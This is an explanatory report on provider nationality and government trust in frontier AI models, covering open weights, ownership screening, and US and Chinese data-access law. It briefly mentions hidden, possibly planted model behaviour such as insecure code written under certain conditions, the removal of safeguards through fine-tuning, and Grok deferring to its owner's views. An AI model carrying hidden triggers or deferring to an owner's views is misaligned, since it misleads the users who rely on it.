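# Provider nationality and government trust in frontier AI models

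## What the nationality of an AI provider means

Governments use AI models to answer questions from the public, draft documents, write software and look for weaknesses in their own networks. Few can buy the best models at home, because the firms that build them are almost all American or Chinese. The British government, for example, built a chatbot that advises small businesses on official rules, and it runs on a model from the American company OpenAI. An official who approves such a purchase wants to know how well the model works and which country its provider is from.

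A provider's nationality is the state or states it is tied to through its incorporation, ownership, location or legal duties. Providers often have ties to more than one country, so "a Chinese model" and "an American model" are imprecise descriptions.

### Weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are the usual American examples. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Lawfare reported that it was within one generation of the American frontier by independent measures.

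Training a frontier AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

The leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models. They sell access over a network to models hosted on their own servers or a cloud company's. Moonshot and several other Chinese firms publish their models' weights. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) draws this contrast between the two countries. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese developers, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Developers seldom release the training data and code as well, so most open-weight models are not fully open-source.

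Under hosted access, every prompt and attached document goes to a machine run by the provider or its cloud partner. The provider can also change the service without telling anyone. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a test of four American and three Chinese models, warns that providers may add instructions and safety filters that customers cannot see, so it limits its conclusions to the services as deployed. Providers can also withdraw the service entirely. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount how Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all customers in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department demanded a licence for supplying them to any foreign person.

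A government that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own infrastructure (domestic hosting) keeps its prompts in the country, and nobody abroad can withdraw its copy. But the model still contains whatever the developer's training put into it, and no provider monitors its use or repairs faults. Users can also remove its safeguards through further training.

Domestic hosting is also expensive. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least sixty-four accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI models. Most users of the largest open-weight models will therefore rent accelerators from a cloud company, so they will still depend on an outside host, though not the model's developer. Having one model also does not guarantee access to its successor. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a Chinese approach that would confine the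 most sensitive models to domestic use.

A government cannot fully inspect an AI model, whether it uses a hosted service or holds the open weights itself. With a hosted service, it sees only the model's answers. With open weights, it has trillions of numbers that nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads code. Trust in this setting means willingness to rely on a system despite being unable to fully inspect it.

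People may be wary of a foreign AI system without relying on it less. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people argued with a system they believed to be either American or Chinese. They changed their attitudes and conceded points at comparable rates, and differed only in being more reluctant to grant the foreign system human-like trust. This result may not apply to governments, because a procurement office works more slowly and takes more advice than a person in a debate.

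### What the label can refer to

Officials who cannot inspect a model rely instead on what they can check about the people and firms behind it. There is no agreement on which of those facts count. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* treats a model's origin as the country of the organisation that developed it. In a letter quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), two US House committee chairmen worry about developers "subject to PRC [People's Republic of China] jurisdiction".

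Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, accepted stricter rules for some foreign models in government and critical infrastructure. The rules would cover models that an entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or operates remotely. The association opposed such rules for public weights that a domestic firm hosts or adapts, unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues. Under this position, Kimi K3 running on an American firm's own servers should face no stricter rules if none of those exceptions applies, even though its developer is Chinese.

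At least six facts are in play:

- Place of incorporation, meaning the state under whose law the company exists. A firm can change this by reorganising on paper.
- Ownership, meaning who holds the shares and can appoint the management.
- Location of staff and training. OpenAI opened a London office in 2023 and built up a team there of more than 100, some of whom work on its frontier models. Hardly anyone would call those models British.
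- The law that can compel the firm to hand over data, alter a product or drop a customer. It usually follows from incorporation, but a state can also put pressure on a firm through people or assets on its territory.
- Place of hosting, meaning where the servers stand and who operates them. The two can differ. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that a rule requiring local storage does not by itself stop a foreign company from accessing and managing the data.
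- Origin of the base weights, meaning who trained the model from which a product starts. Many developers fine-tune, that is, train an existing model further for their own purpose. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, started from a Chinese one in September 2025.

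Even the base weights of a Chinese model may derive partly from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American officials and companies accuse several Chinese firms of doing this to American models on a large scale. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites as evidence that Kimi K3 has identified itself as Anthropic's Claude when asked what it is, and that an earlier Kimi model resembled one Claude model, in how it carries out tasks, more closely than pairs of Claude models resemble each other. A model's account of its own identity is weak evidence, since the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, which can enter training data without any plan to copy. The similarity in behaviour is stronger evidence.

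### What governments worry about

A provider's nationality is a proxy for four separate concerns: leaked data, hidden behaviour, withdrawn access and foreign influence over content. The six facts are more relevant to some of these concerns than to others.

The risk of a data leak depends on where the model runs and who can give orders to the people running it. The origin of the weights matters little to this risk, provided the surrounding software does not send anything back to the developer.

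Hidden behaviour is anything in a model that its user did not ask for and would not notice, such as a tendency to write insecure code under particular conditions. Somebody may have planted it, or it may have arisen by accident. It depends on who trained the weights and on what data, so moving the model to another country's servers does not change it.

Hosting also affects the risk of losing access, as does the law that binds the provider. An alliance with the provider's country does not protect against this risk, since the withdrawal of June 2026 affected users in friendly countries along with everyone else. A government that holds the weights and the machines to run them faces little risk of losing access, at least to the model it already has.

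The evidence on whether a provider's home government influences what its models say is mixed. In a letter quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the House chairmen wrote that federal testing had found leading Chinese models repeating Communist Party narratives far more often than comparable American systems. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models' answers to two standard questionnaires about morals and values with the answers of people in both countries. All the models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese, although Chinese regulations require domestic models to embed socialist values.

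The findings are compatible, because a developer's nationality may predict what a model says on subjects that Beijing treats as sensitive but very little about its general outlook. *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish government report from the Psychological Defence Agency, notes that developers around the world now build products on Chinese models because they are good and much cheaper. The influence can therefore reach people who don't know they are using a Chinese model.

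### Hard cases

In each of these cases the facts lead to more than one country.

| Case | Facts pointing one way | Facts pointing another way | Concerns left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on an American company's server | China: developer, base weights | United States: host, servers, law over the data | Hidden behaviour, content |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | China: base weights | United States: maker and owner. United States and Europe: part of the training | Hidden behaviour, content |
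| Google DeepMind | Britain: founding, headquarters | United States: parent company, new head, law over the parent | Withdrawn access, data |
| Manus | China: founding, early investors, talent and technology | Singapore: headquarters. United States: lead investor in 2025 | Who can compel the firm, and so data and access |

When an American company downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines, requests go to that company, and Moonshot cannot turn the service off. For an American agency, this largely removes the risk that Beijing will obtain its data or cut off its access. A French or Indian ministry using the same server faces those risks from the United States instead. Hosting the model in America does not change its weights, so anything hidden in them remains. Not all American officials consider American hosting a sufficient safeguard. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration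 was weighing an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Composer 2 is a harder case because its maker changed the weights. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched this model for writing software in March 2026. After users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, the company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

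Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the choice of Kimi K2.5 as the base model in engineering terms. The company compared possible base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted its own code, how well they tracked a program's state and how efficiently they would run. It trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts realistic tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour good solutions. Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 on Cursor's own benchmark, and Composer 2 scores 61.3.

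Kimi's Chinese origin matters little here to the risks of leaked data and withdrawn access. Moonshot's public statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), describes Cursor's use of Kimi as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. Cursor ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe during the reinforcement learning.

The share of computing that went into the base is a poor guide to how much hidden behaviour and content a model inherits from it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights, handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's own share at 85 percent. Even with a small share of the computing, a base model can supply most of the answers on subjects that later, code-heavy training hardly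 touches.

The House chairmen opened their investigation of Chinese models in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. In August, SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere for $60 billion in stock (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The sale gave SpaceX ownership of Composer 2 but did not change what the model's weights had inherited from Kimi.

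Google DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and still had its headquarters there when Fortune (2025) reported on its new partnership with the British government. Google bought it in 2014, but its co-founder Demis Hassabis kept running it from London, and in recent years it took over the other AI work of its parent company, Alphabet. ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026) describes the result: "Externally, DeepMind was a US takeover. Internally, it became a British one." That arrangement ended in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and leadership passed to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View, California.

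Woodward and Rogoyski count Britain among the states without a frontier laboratory and call DeepMind's most capable models American products. That seems right where the concern is losing access, and it would have been right before August too, because an American order to Alphabet would apply to its London subsidiary's products wherever they were designed. DeepMind's London headquarters matters more for whether the people who build the models will listen to British officials. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes the outcome for Britain as "influence but not sovereign control".

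Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The company started in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. Its early backers reportedly included the Chinese firms Tencent and ZhenFund (Fortune, 2025). The American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that year (The Wire China, *Manus, Meta and a Deal*, 2026). In *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, Gordon (2026) asks whether such a company is Chinese, Singaporean or both.

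Governments could not rely on the firm's Singapore address to tell who could give it orders. Chinese officials pointed to the firm's continued reliance on Chinese talent and technology, blocked its sale to the American company Meta, and reportedly barred its two co-founders from leaving China.

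## Ownership and investment screening

To find out who can direct a company like Manus, officials examine its shareholders and the rights attached to their shares rather than relying on its address. Investment screening, the government review of foreign investments on security grounds, lets them demand this information, attach conditions to a deal or block it.

### Ownership, control and influence

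An owner holds shares in a company and has a claim on its profits. Control is the power to decide important matters, such as who runs the company and what it sells. Influence is the ability to affect those decisions without the power to make them. A majority of the votes normally gives an investor control, but a much smaller stake can too if a contract grants the investor enough decision-making power.

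American rules spell this out. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations), a foreign investor has control if it can determine important matters by any means, whether or not it ever does so. Those matters include the budget, major contracts, the choice of senior managers and the handling of confidential technical information. The regulation gives worked examples:

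- 7 percent of the voting shares plus the right to terminate significant contracts is control.
- 9 percent plus a veto over the dismissal of senior executives is control.
- 13 percent plus one of seven board seats, with only the standard protections for minority shareholders, is not control.
- 20 percent with an irrevocable agreement to stay passive is not control.

At an AI developer, the investor with a 9 percent stake could stop the rest of the board from removing a chief executive for releasing a model too early.

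The United States can review some foreign investments that don't give the investor control. According to FindLaw, a stake qualifies if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a seat on the board (even as an observer), or a say in substantive decisions beyond voting its shares. This rule covers businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

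The Chinese state has gained board seats through very small stakes. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models. The shares gave the state-backed company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

### One deal before the American committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary. In 2024 it considered a purchase of shares in Cerebras, a Californian AI chip maker, by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Cerebras does not develop frontier models, but a foreign stake in a company that does would go through the same process.

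GovCon Wire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* put the purchase at $335 million, for a stake of more than 5 percent in Cerebras. The companies voluntarily notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Filing is compulsory in some cases. The eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires it when an investor in which a foreign state holds at least 49 percent acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive American business. A sovereign wealth fund can therefore buy a few percent of an AI developer without having to file on this ground.

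The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. Cerebras and G42 changed their deal while the committee was examining it. According to NBC Miami, G42 would now take non-voting shares, and the companies withdrew their notice because they thought such a purchase needed no review. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reported that the committee was still considering the withdrawal six months later, and that Cerebras had again postponed its stock-market listing. The committee cleared the deal at the end of March 2025.

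G42's non-voting shares gave it no shareholder vote at Cerebras, but it could still influence the company as its largest customer. G42 had supplied 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and few companies would ignore the wishes of such a customer.

If the committee finds a risk, it usually tries conditions first. It can require the investor to stay away from certain technology, or the company to appoint a government-approved security officer. G42 had already accepted similar terms when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. CP24 reported that G42 had to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States to get that deal cleared.

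The committee cannot block a deal itself. It can recommend that the President block an investment or unwind it after completion, according to Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Key Questions Answered* (2025). In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, almost three years after ByteDance had bought the app that business grew from.

### British and European screening

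Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, covers buyers of every nationality, including British ones. A buyer must notify the government before its holding passes 25 percent, passes 50 percent or reaches 75 percent of the shares or votes in a company active in one of 17 sensitive areas. A deal completed without this notification is legally void. Ministers can also review smaller deals that give a buyer "material influence" over a company, and purchases of assets such as software and algorithms. Their first prohibition, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

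AI is one of the 17 areas, but the original definition covers only systems for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. Read narrowly, it could exclude the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, but it would probably still cover the developer of a frontier model that finds weaknesses in software. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the areas.

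*Regulation (EU) 2026/1386*, which the EU adopted in June 2026, requires prior approval when an investor from outside the EU gains "effective participation" in the management or control of a company that works on listed AI technologies. Participation can come from shares, board seats, contracts or the investor's leverage as a supplier. Each member state may set its own percentage thresholds. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, the listed technologies include general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category EU law uses for the most capable models.

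Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that all 27 member states already have screening laws, so the regulation's requirement to have one changes nothing in practice. The regulation does extend screening to EU subsidiaries of foreign investors, which the 2019 rules covered only in cases of circumvention. National authorities must all consider whether the investor is likely to pursue a foreign state's policy, whether its ownership is opaque, and whether foreign law obliges it to share information with intelligence services without due process or oversight. The national authority decides after hearing from other member states and the European Commission, and may forbid or unwind a deal only if milder measures would not work.

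| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which investors | Foreign | All | Non-EU, including through EU subsidiaries |
| Smallest stake covered | No minimum if it brings control, technical access or a board seat | Over 25 percent for compulsory notice; material influence for call-in | Effective participation; states may set percentages |
| First stage of review | 45 days | 30 working days | 45 days |
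| Reach back to closed deals | No fixed limit | Normally five years | At least 15 months, or 24 if the investor skipped a compulsory filing |
| Status | In force | In force | Applies from 17 January 2028 |

These laws protect the country that hosts the company, which is often not the country that uses its models. The EU regulation covers investments in companies established in the EU, such as the French developer Mistral. It does not cover a foreign fund's purchase of shares in OpenAI, nor does it require approval when an American company opens a European office. The British act also covers foreign companies that supply British customers, but ministers would struggle to enforce an order against an American company and its Gulf investor. A European ministry that uses an American model therefore depends mainly on CFIUS to examine the provider's shareholders, and CFIUS considers only risks to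 the United States.

### American money in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts outbound investment. The U.S. Department of the Treasury proposed a rule in 2024, in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, and the final version took effect in January 2025. The rule covers American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. Some transactions are "notifiable" and others "prohibited", according to the outline in Lexaris' *31 CFR Part 850*.

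The rules for AI depend on a system's purpose and the number of computing operations used to train it. American investors may not fund a Chinese company's development of systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or of any system trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The limit is ten times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Investors must report deals that involve systems above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or systems meant for uses such as cyber security and robot control. Purchases of publicly traded shares are generally exempt. Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 and ordered the Treasury to write new regulations.

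A threshold based on training fits companies that build large models better than companies that build products on top of them. It fit Manus poorly because the company's agent ran on other developers' models. Sacra reports that the Treasury reviewed the American fund Benchmark's investment in Manus in May 2025. That month, according to Fortune, the Republican senator John Cornyn attacked Benchmark for helping to "subsidize our biggest adversary in AI".

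### What a government customer gains from screening

Screening can make a provider's nationality easier to classify. CFIUS keeps some foreign investors out of American developers, and the outbound rule keeps American investors out of Chinese ones, so fewer companies have both American and Chinese owners.

Investment screening can also produce safeguards that a customer relies on, such as a ban on an investor's access to weights or user data, but the customer has to know about them. CFIUS proceedings are confidential, so a ministry in another country that buys a model usually does not know what the provider has promised, while the American departments on the committee do.

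A review can harm a company's reputation before the reviewers reach any finding. Cerebras lost months and Manus's investor angered a senator, although neither case showed that a foreign owner had misused anything. A procurement officer should treat an open review as a reason to ask questions, since the committee clears some of the deals it reviews.

### Contractors with classified work

American companies that need access to classified information face a separate test of "foreign ownership, control or influence". CFIUS reviews transactions, but this test applies for as long as a company holds its clearance, and the company must report changes.

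The contractor fills in a form that asks whether foreign holders have 5 percent or more of any class of its shares. The form also asks about foreign directors, foreign debt and revenue from foreign customers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then decides how much protection the contractor needs. If a foreign shareholder cannot appoint a director, a formal board resolution may be enough. If the shareholder has a board seat but does not control the contractor, the contractor signs an agreement that limits what that director can see. A foreign owner with control may have to transfer its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances and keep little beyond its claim on the profits.

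This guarantee is stricter than anything a buyer can infer from a country label, but it applies only to the company that handles the secrets. If a cleared cloud company runs a model on a classified network and the developer never sees the prompts, the test may not cover the developer's shareholders. It also doesn't cover what the developer put into the weights during training.

### Manus changes hands twice

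When Meta bought Manus in December 2025, it tried to settle by contract whether Manus was a Chinese company. Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reported Meta's promise that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China. This answered the American objections to Manus's shareholders.

On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to undo Meta's acquisition of Manus. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains why the agency had authority over a Singapore company with an American owner. China's 2021 investment security rules cover direct and indirect foreign investments that may affect national security, and let the agency review deals even when nobody has notified it. Officials had also considered export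 controls and data-transfer rules, but neither gave them power to reverse a sale. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It referred to the purchase of the Manus "project", not a particular legal entity, and O'Melveny reads this as a sign that Beijing was more concerned with the underlying Chinese business than with its corporate form. No earlier order under the 2021 rules had unwound a completed deal.

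In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By August, a group of former investors, including the Chinese firms Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, had bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the Meta deal, did not join the buyback and that Tencent took over its stake. Tencent is now the largest shareholder. In October, Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) described the company's attempt to find opportunities outside China as a failure.

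A government office that subscribed to Manus in January 2026 was buying from a subsidiary of Meta. By the end of the summer, its supplier's main shareholder was Tencent, although the office had signed nothing new. An ownership check at the time of purchase would not have revealed this change. The office would have needed a contract that required notice of any change of owner and allowed it to cancel and take its data.

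### Anthropic's rule for its customers

Providers screen by ownership too. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another country where it does not offer its models. Until then, a Chinese group could get access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such groups to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to advance their own AI and the Chinese military.

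Anthropic's rule treats the owner's country as a better guide than the customer's address, as Beijing did with Manus, which had built its early agent partly on Anthropic's Claude. Tencent is Manus's largest shareholder, but whether Manus crosses the rule's 50 percent line depends on the combined holdings of all its Chinese corporate owners. A numerical line is easy to apply, but companies can easily stay below it. A company whose 40 percent Chinese shareholder holds a set of vetoes could be under Chinese control by the American definition and still fall below the line. Anthropic would have grounds to refuse such a customer, because its rule also refers more generally to ownership structures that bring control from an unsupported country.

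### Gulf funds in American developers

State-backed funds from the Gulf hold shares in several leading American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's funding round of October 2024. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and MGX co-led Anthropic's round in February 2026. Both funds also invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alongside Saudi and Omani investors. SpaceX, a rocket company with large American defence contracts, bought xAI in February 2026 and paid in its own shares, so those investors became SpaceX shareholders.

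The developers did not announce any board seats for these funds. Two of the developers have also separated control from ownership. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose most of its directors. Based on public information, the funds' stakes look more like Cerebras's non-voting shares than the 9 percent holding with a veto.

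Investors can still gain influence without formal rights. In a leaked memo of July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that he wanted Gulf investment but recognised that the prospect of further funding would give the investors some soft power. Developers need enormous sums for computing, and Gulf governments can offer sites and electricity for data centres as well as money, as the United Arab Emirates does under a partnership with the United States. An investor who may provide more funding can expect a developer to listen to its views on where to build or which customers to serve.

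Ownership can also be hard to see because a state can invest through a fund that somebody else manages. The eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* exempts some of these indirect investments from CFIUS's review of non-controlling stakes, even if the foreign investor sits on the fund's advisory board. The exemption makes sense where the investor has no say and learns nothing confidential, but it means CFIUS filings do not provide a complete list of the states with money in a provider.

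### State shareholders in Chinese developers

Chinese developers also have state investors, to varying degrees. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China found in a joint report that leading developers withstand heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List of companies under export restrictions, took money in 2025 from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It had earlier taken money from a fund of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew with money from its founder's hedge fund.

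A city government that buys shares in a local AI company may mainly want jobs and tax revenue. Its stake shows that the company has official backing and possibly a director to consult, but it is weak evidence that anyone directs what the model says. Private ownership is also weak evidence of independence, since Chinese law binds privately owned DeepSeek as firmly as state-backed Zhipu. For a foreign government worried that China could compel a company to cooperate, state shareholding matters little once the company is in China. It is more useful for predicting whether the company can keep selling below cost, and so whether its current prices will last.

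### Do owners steer what models do?

The House committee argues that a company adopting an AI model also brings in the influence of those who "developed and trained it". That is plausible for developers, who choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. Shareholders' influence is less direct, because they have to get managers to change the model's training or instructions.

The clearest public example of an owner's influence is xAI's chatbot Grok. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about contested political subjects. xAI said the model had looked for what the company or Musk might think because it had no opinion of its own, and the company changed the model's instructions. On this account, Musk's views affected the answers without any order from him. But Musk founded, ran and controlled xAI, and nobody has published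 comparable evidence about a fund that owns a few percent of an AI company.

China's content rules, discussed earlier, apply regardless of who owns the provider, so a model's refusal to discuss a subject that Beijing treats as sensitive does not prove that a shareholder intervened. A new owner inherits the existing weights, as SpaceX did with Composer 2, but can change a hosted model's instructions in an afternoon.

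One counterargument is that large AI companies increasingly have too many shareholders for any one of them to control the company. A stock-market listing spreads ownership among more investors, requires the company to publish accounts and usually reveals its largest shareholders. An investor who wants to change the model's behaviour must then persuade a board that answers to thousands of other shareholders.

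The reply is convincing when the concern is a small foreign fund, but weaker when a founder keeps shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its equity, so Meta's listing has done little to limit his power. A listing also does not free a company from its home country's laws. Zhipu gained many new shareholders when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Chinese authorities can still give it orders.

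## Where data goes and whose law reaches it

A government can order a company on its territory to hand over customers' data, whoever owns the company. When an agency uses a foreign AI model, the data at risk are its prompts, any attached documents and the model's answers.

### Residency, sovereignty and operational control

Data residency means that data stays in a given territory. An American cloud company can offer it by keeping a customer's files in Frankfurt. Data sovereignty means that only the customer's own state has legal authority over the data. Storing the files in Frankfurt doesn't provide this, because American courts can still give the company orders. Operational control is the practical ability to read the data, change the software or switch the service off. Whoever holds the administrator accounts has this control, wherever the servers are.

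A state can keep sovereignty over data held abroad. Estonia stores backup copies of government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Estonian officials control them. A 2017 treaty gives the site an immunity similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter it.

Storing data locally is not enough either. TikTok stored most of its European users' data outside China, but engineers in China could access it remotely. The Irish data-protection regulator treated this access as a transfer to China and fined the company €530 million in May 2025, a decision TikTok has challenged. The European Commission concedes in its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that local storage has only partly met the needs of public bodies.

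### One prompt, step by step

Suppose an official at an immigration office in an EU country pastes an asylum applicant's file into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The office rents the model from an American developer, which runs it on an American cloud company's servers.

The prompt first passes through the office's own computers, where a security tool or chat application may keep a copy. Encryption then protects the text as it crosses the internet, but telecoms companies can still see which service the official contacted, when, and roughly how much data went each way. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that the size and timing of encrypted packets were often enough to tell whether a chatbot conversation was about a chosen topic.

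The service decrypts the prompt at the data centre so the model can process it. The cloud company's staff don't normally look at it, but they control the machines and could obey an order to copy it. A customer that only stores files in the cloud can encrypt them with a key the cloud company never sees. This works much less well for AI, which needs the plain text. Some newer chips decrypt data only inside the processor, which shuts out the cloud company's administrators, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker, usually the American company Nvidia.

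The model provider can see the whole conversation, and stores it if the service offers a chat history. If the model searches the web, a search company also receives a query, which might contain the applicant's name. Buying the model through a cloud company can keep the conversation from the model's developer. Amazon, for example, built its Bedrock service so that model developers do not receive customers' prompts.

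Providers also check prompts automatically for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking, and keep logs so that staff can investigate. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept prompts sent through its API, the interface that lets other software use its models, for up to 30 days. Anthropic could keep prompts that its systems had flagged for up to two years. Such checks could easily flag an asylum file that describes torture or a bombing, and an employee of the provider might then read it. Some customers can negotiate shorter storage or none.

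A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a New York judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected many API customers who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but not those whose agreements required OpenAI to retain none of their data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

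### How American law reaches data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. The act requires any provider under American jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. This can include a European company that does business in the United States.

The act kept the usual safeguards of a criminal investigation. To read the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that a particular account holds evidence of a crime. A subpoena or a lesser court order can be enough for records such as names and log-in times. The provider can ask the court to cancel the demand. One express ground for doing so is that disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States,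 such as Britain or Australia.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government require American providers to help collect the communications of non-Americans abroad for foreign intelligence rather than criminal investigations. A special court reviews the programme's rules every year but does not approve individual targets, and the government need not suspect them of any crime. The government reported roughly 290,000 targets for 2024.

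Foreign officials are obvious targets of section 702, because the statute defines foreign intelligence to include information about a foreign power that bears on American foreign affairs. No public ruling explains how section 702 applies to AI prompts, but the statute covers companies that offer remote computing. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2024 renewal extended the duty to help with surveillance to many companies that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A data-centre operator would therefore find it hard to argue that the law doesn't apply.

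It is unclear how often European governments' data reaches American authorities in these ways. Amazon reports that since 2020 it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that such a disclosure had never happened, but that he could not guarantee it never would. These statements are good evidence that criminal warrants for such data are rare, but weaker evidence about section 702, because secrecy rules let companies publish only broad ranges for the number of intelligence demands they receive.

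### How Chinese law reaches data

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help. The law does not require court approval for a request and sets out no procedure for a company to contest one before a judge. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when police or state-security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Those bodies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but the approval comes from within the state apparatus, not from a court.

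Legal scholars disagree about how much Article 7 adds. Many foreign officials read it as a general duty to spy on request. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, argues that it is closer to a statement of principle and that other Chinese laws contain more concrete powers. Even if Daum is right, a foreign customer gains little, since a Chinese company that received a demand under one of those laws could hardly refuse it or tell its customers.

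American and Chinese law differ most in criminal cases, where American investigators need a judge's warrant to read someone's messages. The difference is smaller when intelligence agencies target foreigners, because neither country requires a judge to individually approve surveillance of the immigration official. But an American court reviews the surveillance programme's rules, the government publishes figures, and companies can challenge demands, while Chinese law has no comparable safeguards. Yahoo challenged an earlier version of the American programme in 2007 and 2008 but lost.

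Neither country's law can make a developer produce a prompt that it never received.

### The orders against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot app sends prompts to China. The company said in its privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers there, and in 2025 regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against it under data-protection law.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first to act. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what data it collected, on what legal basis, and where it stored the data. The two companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

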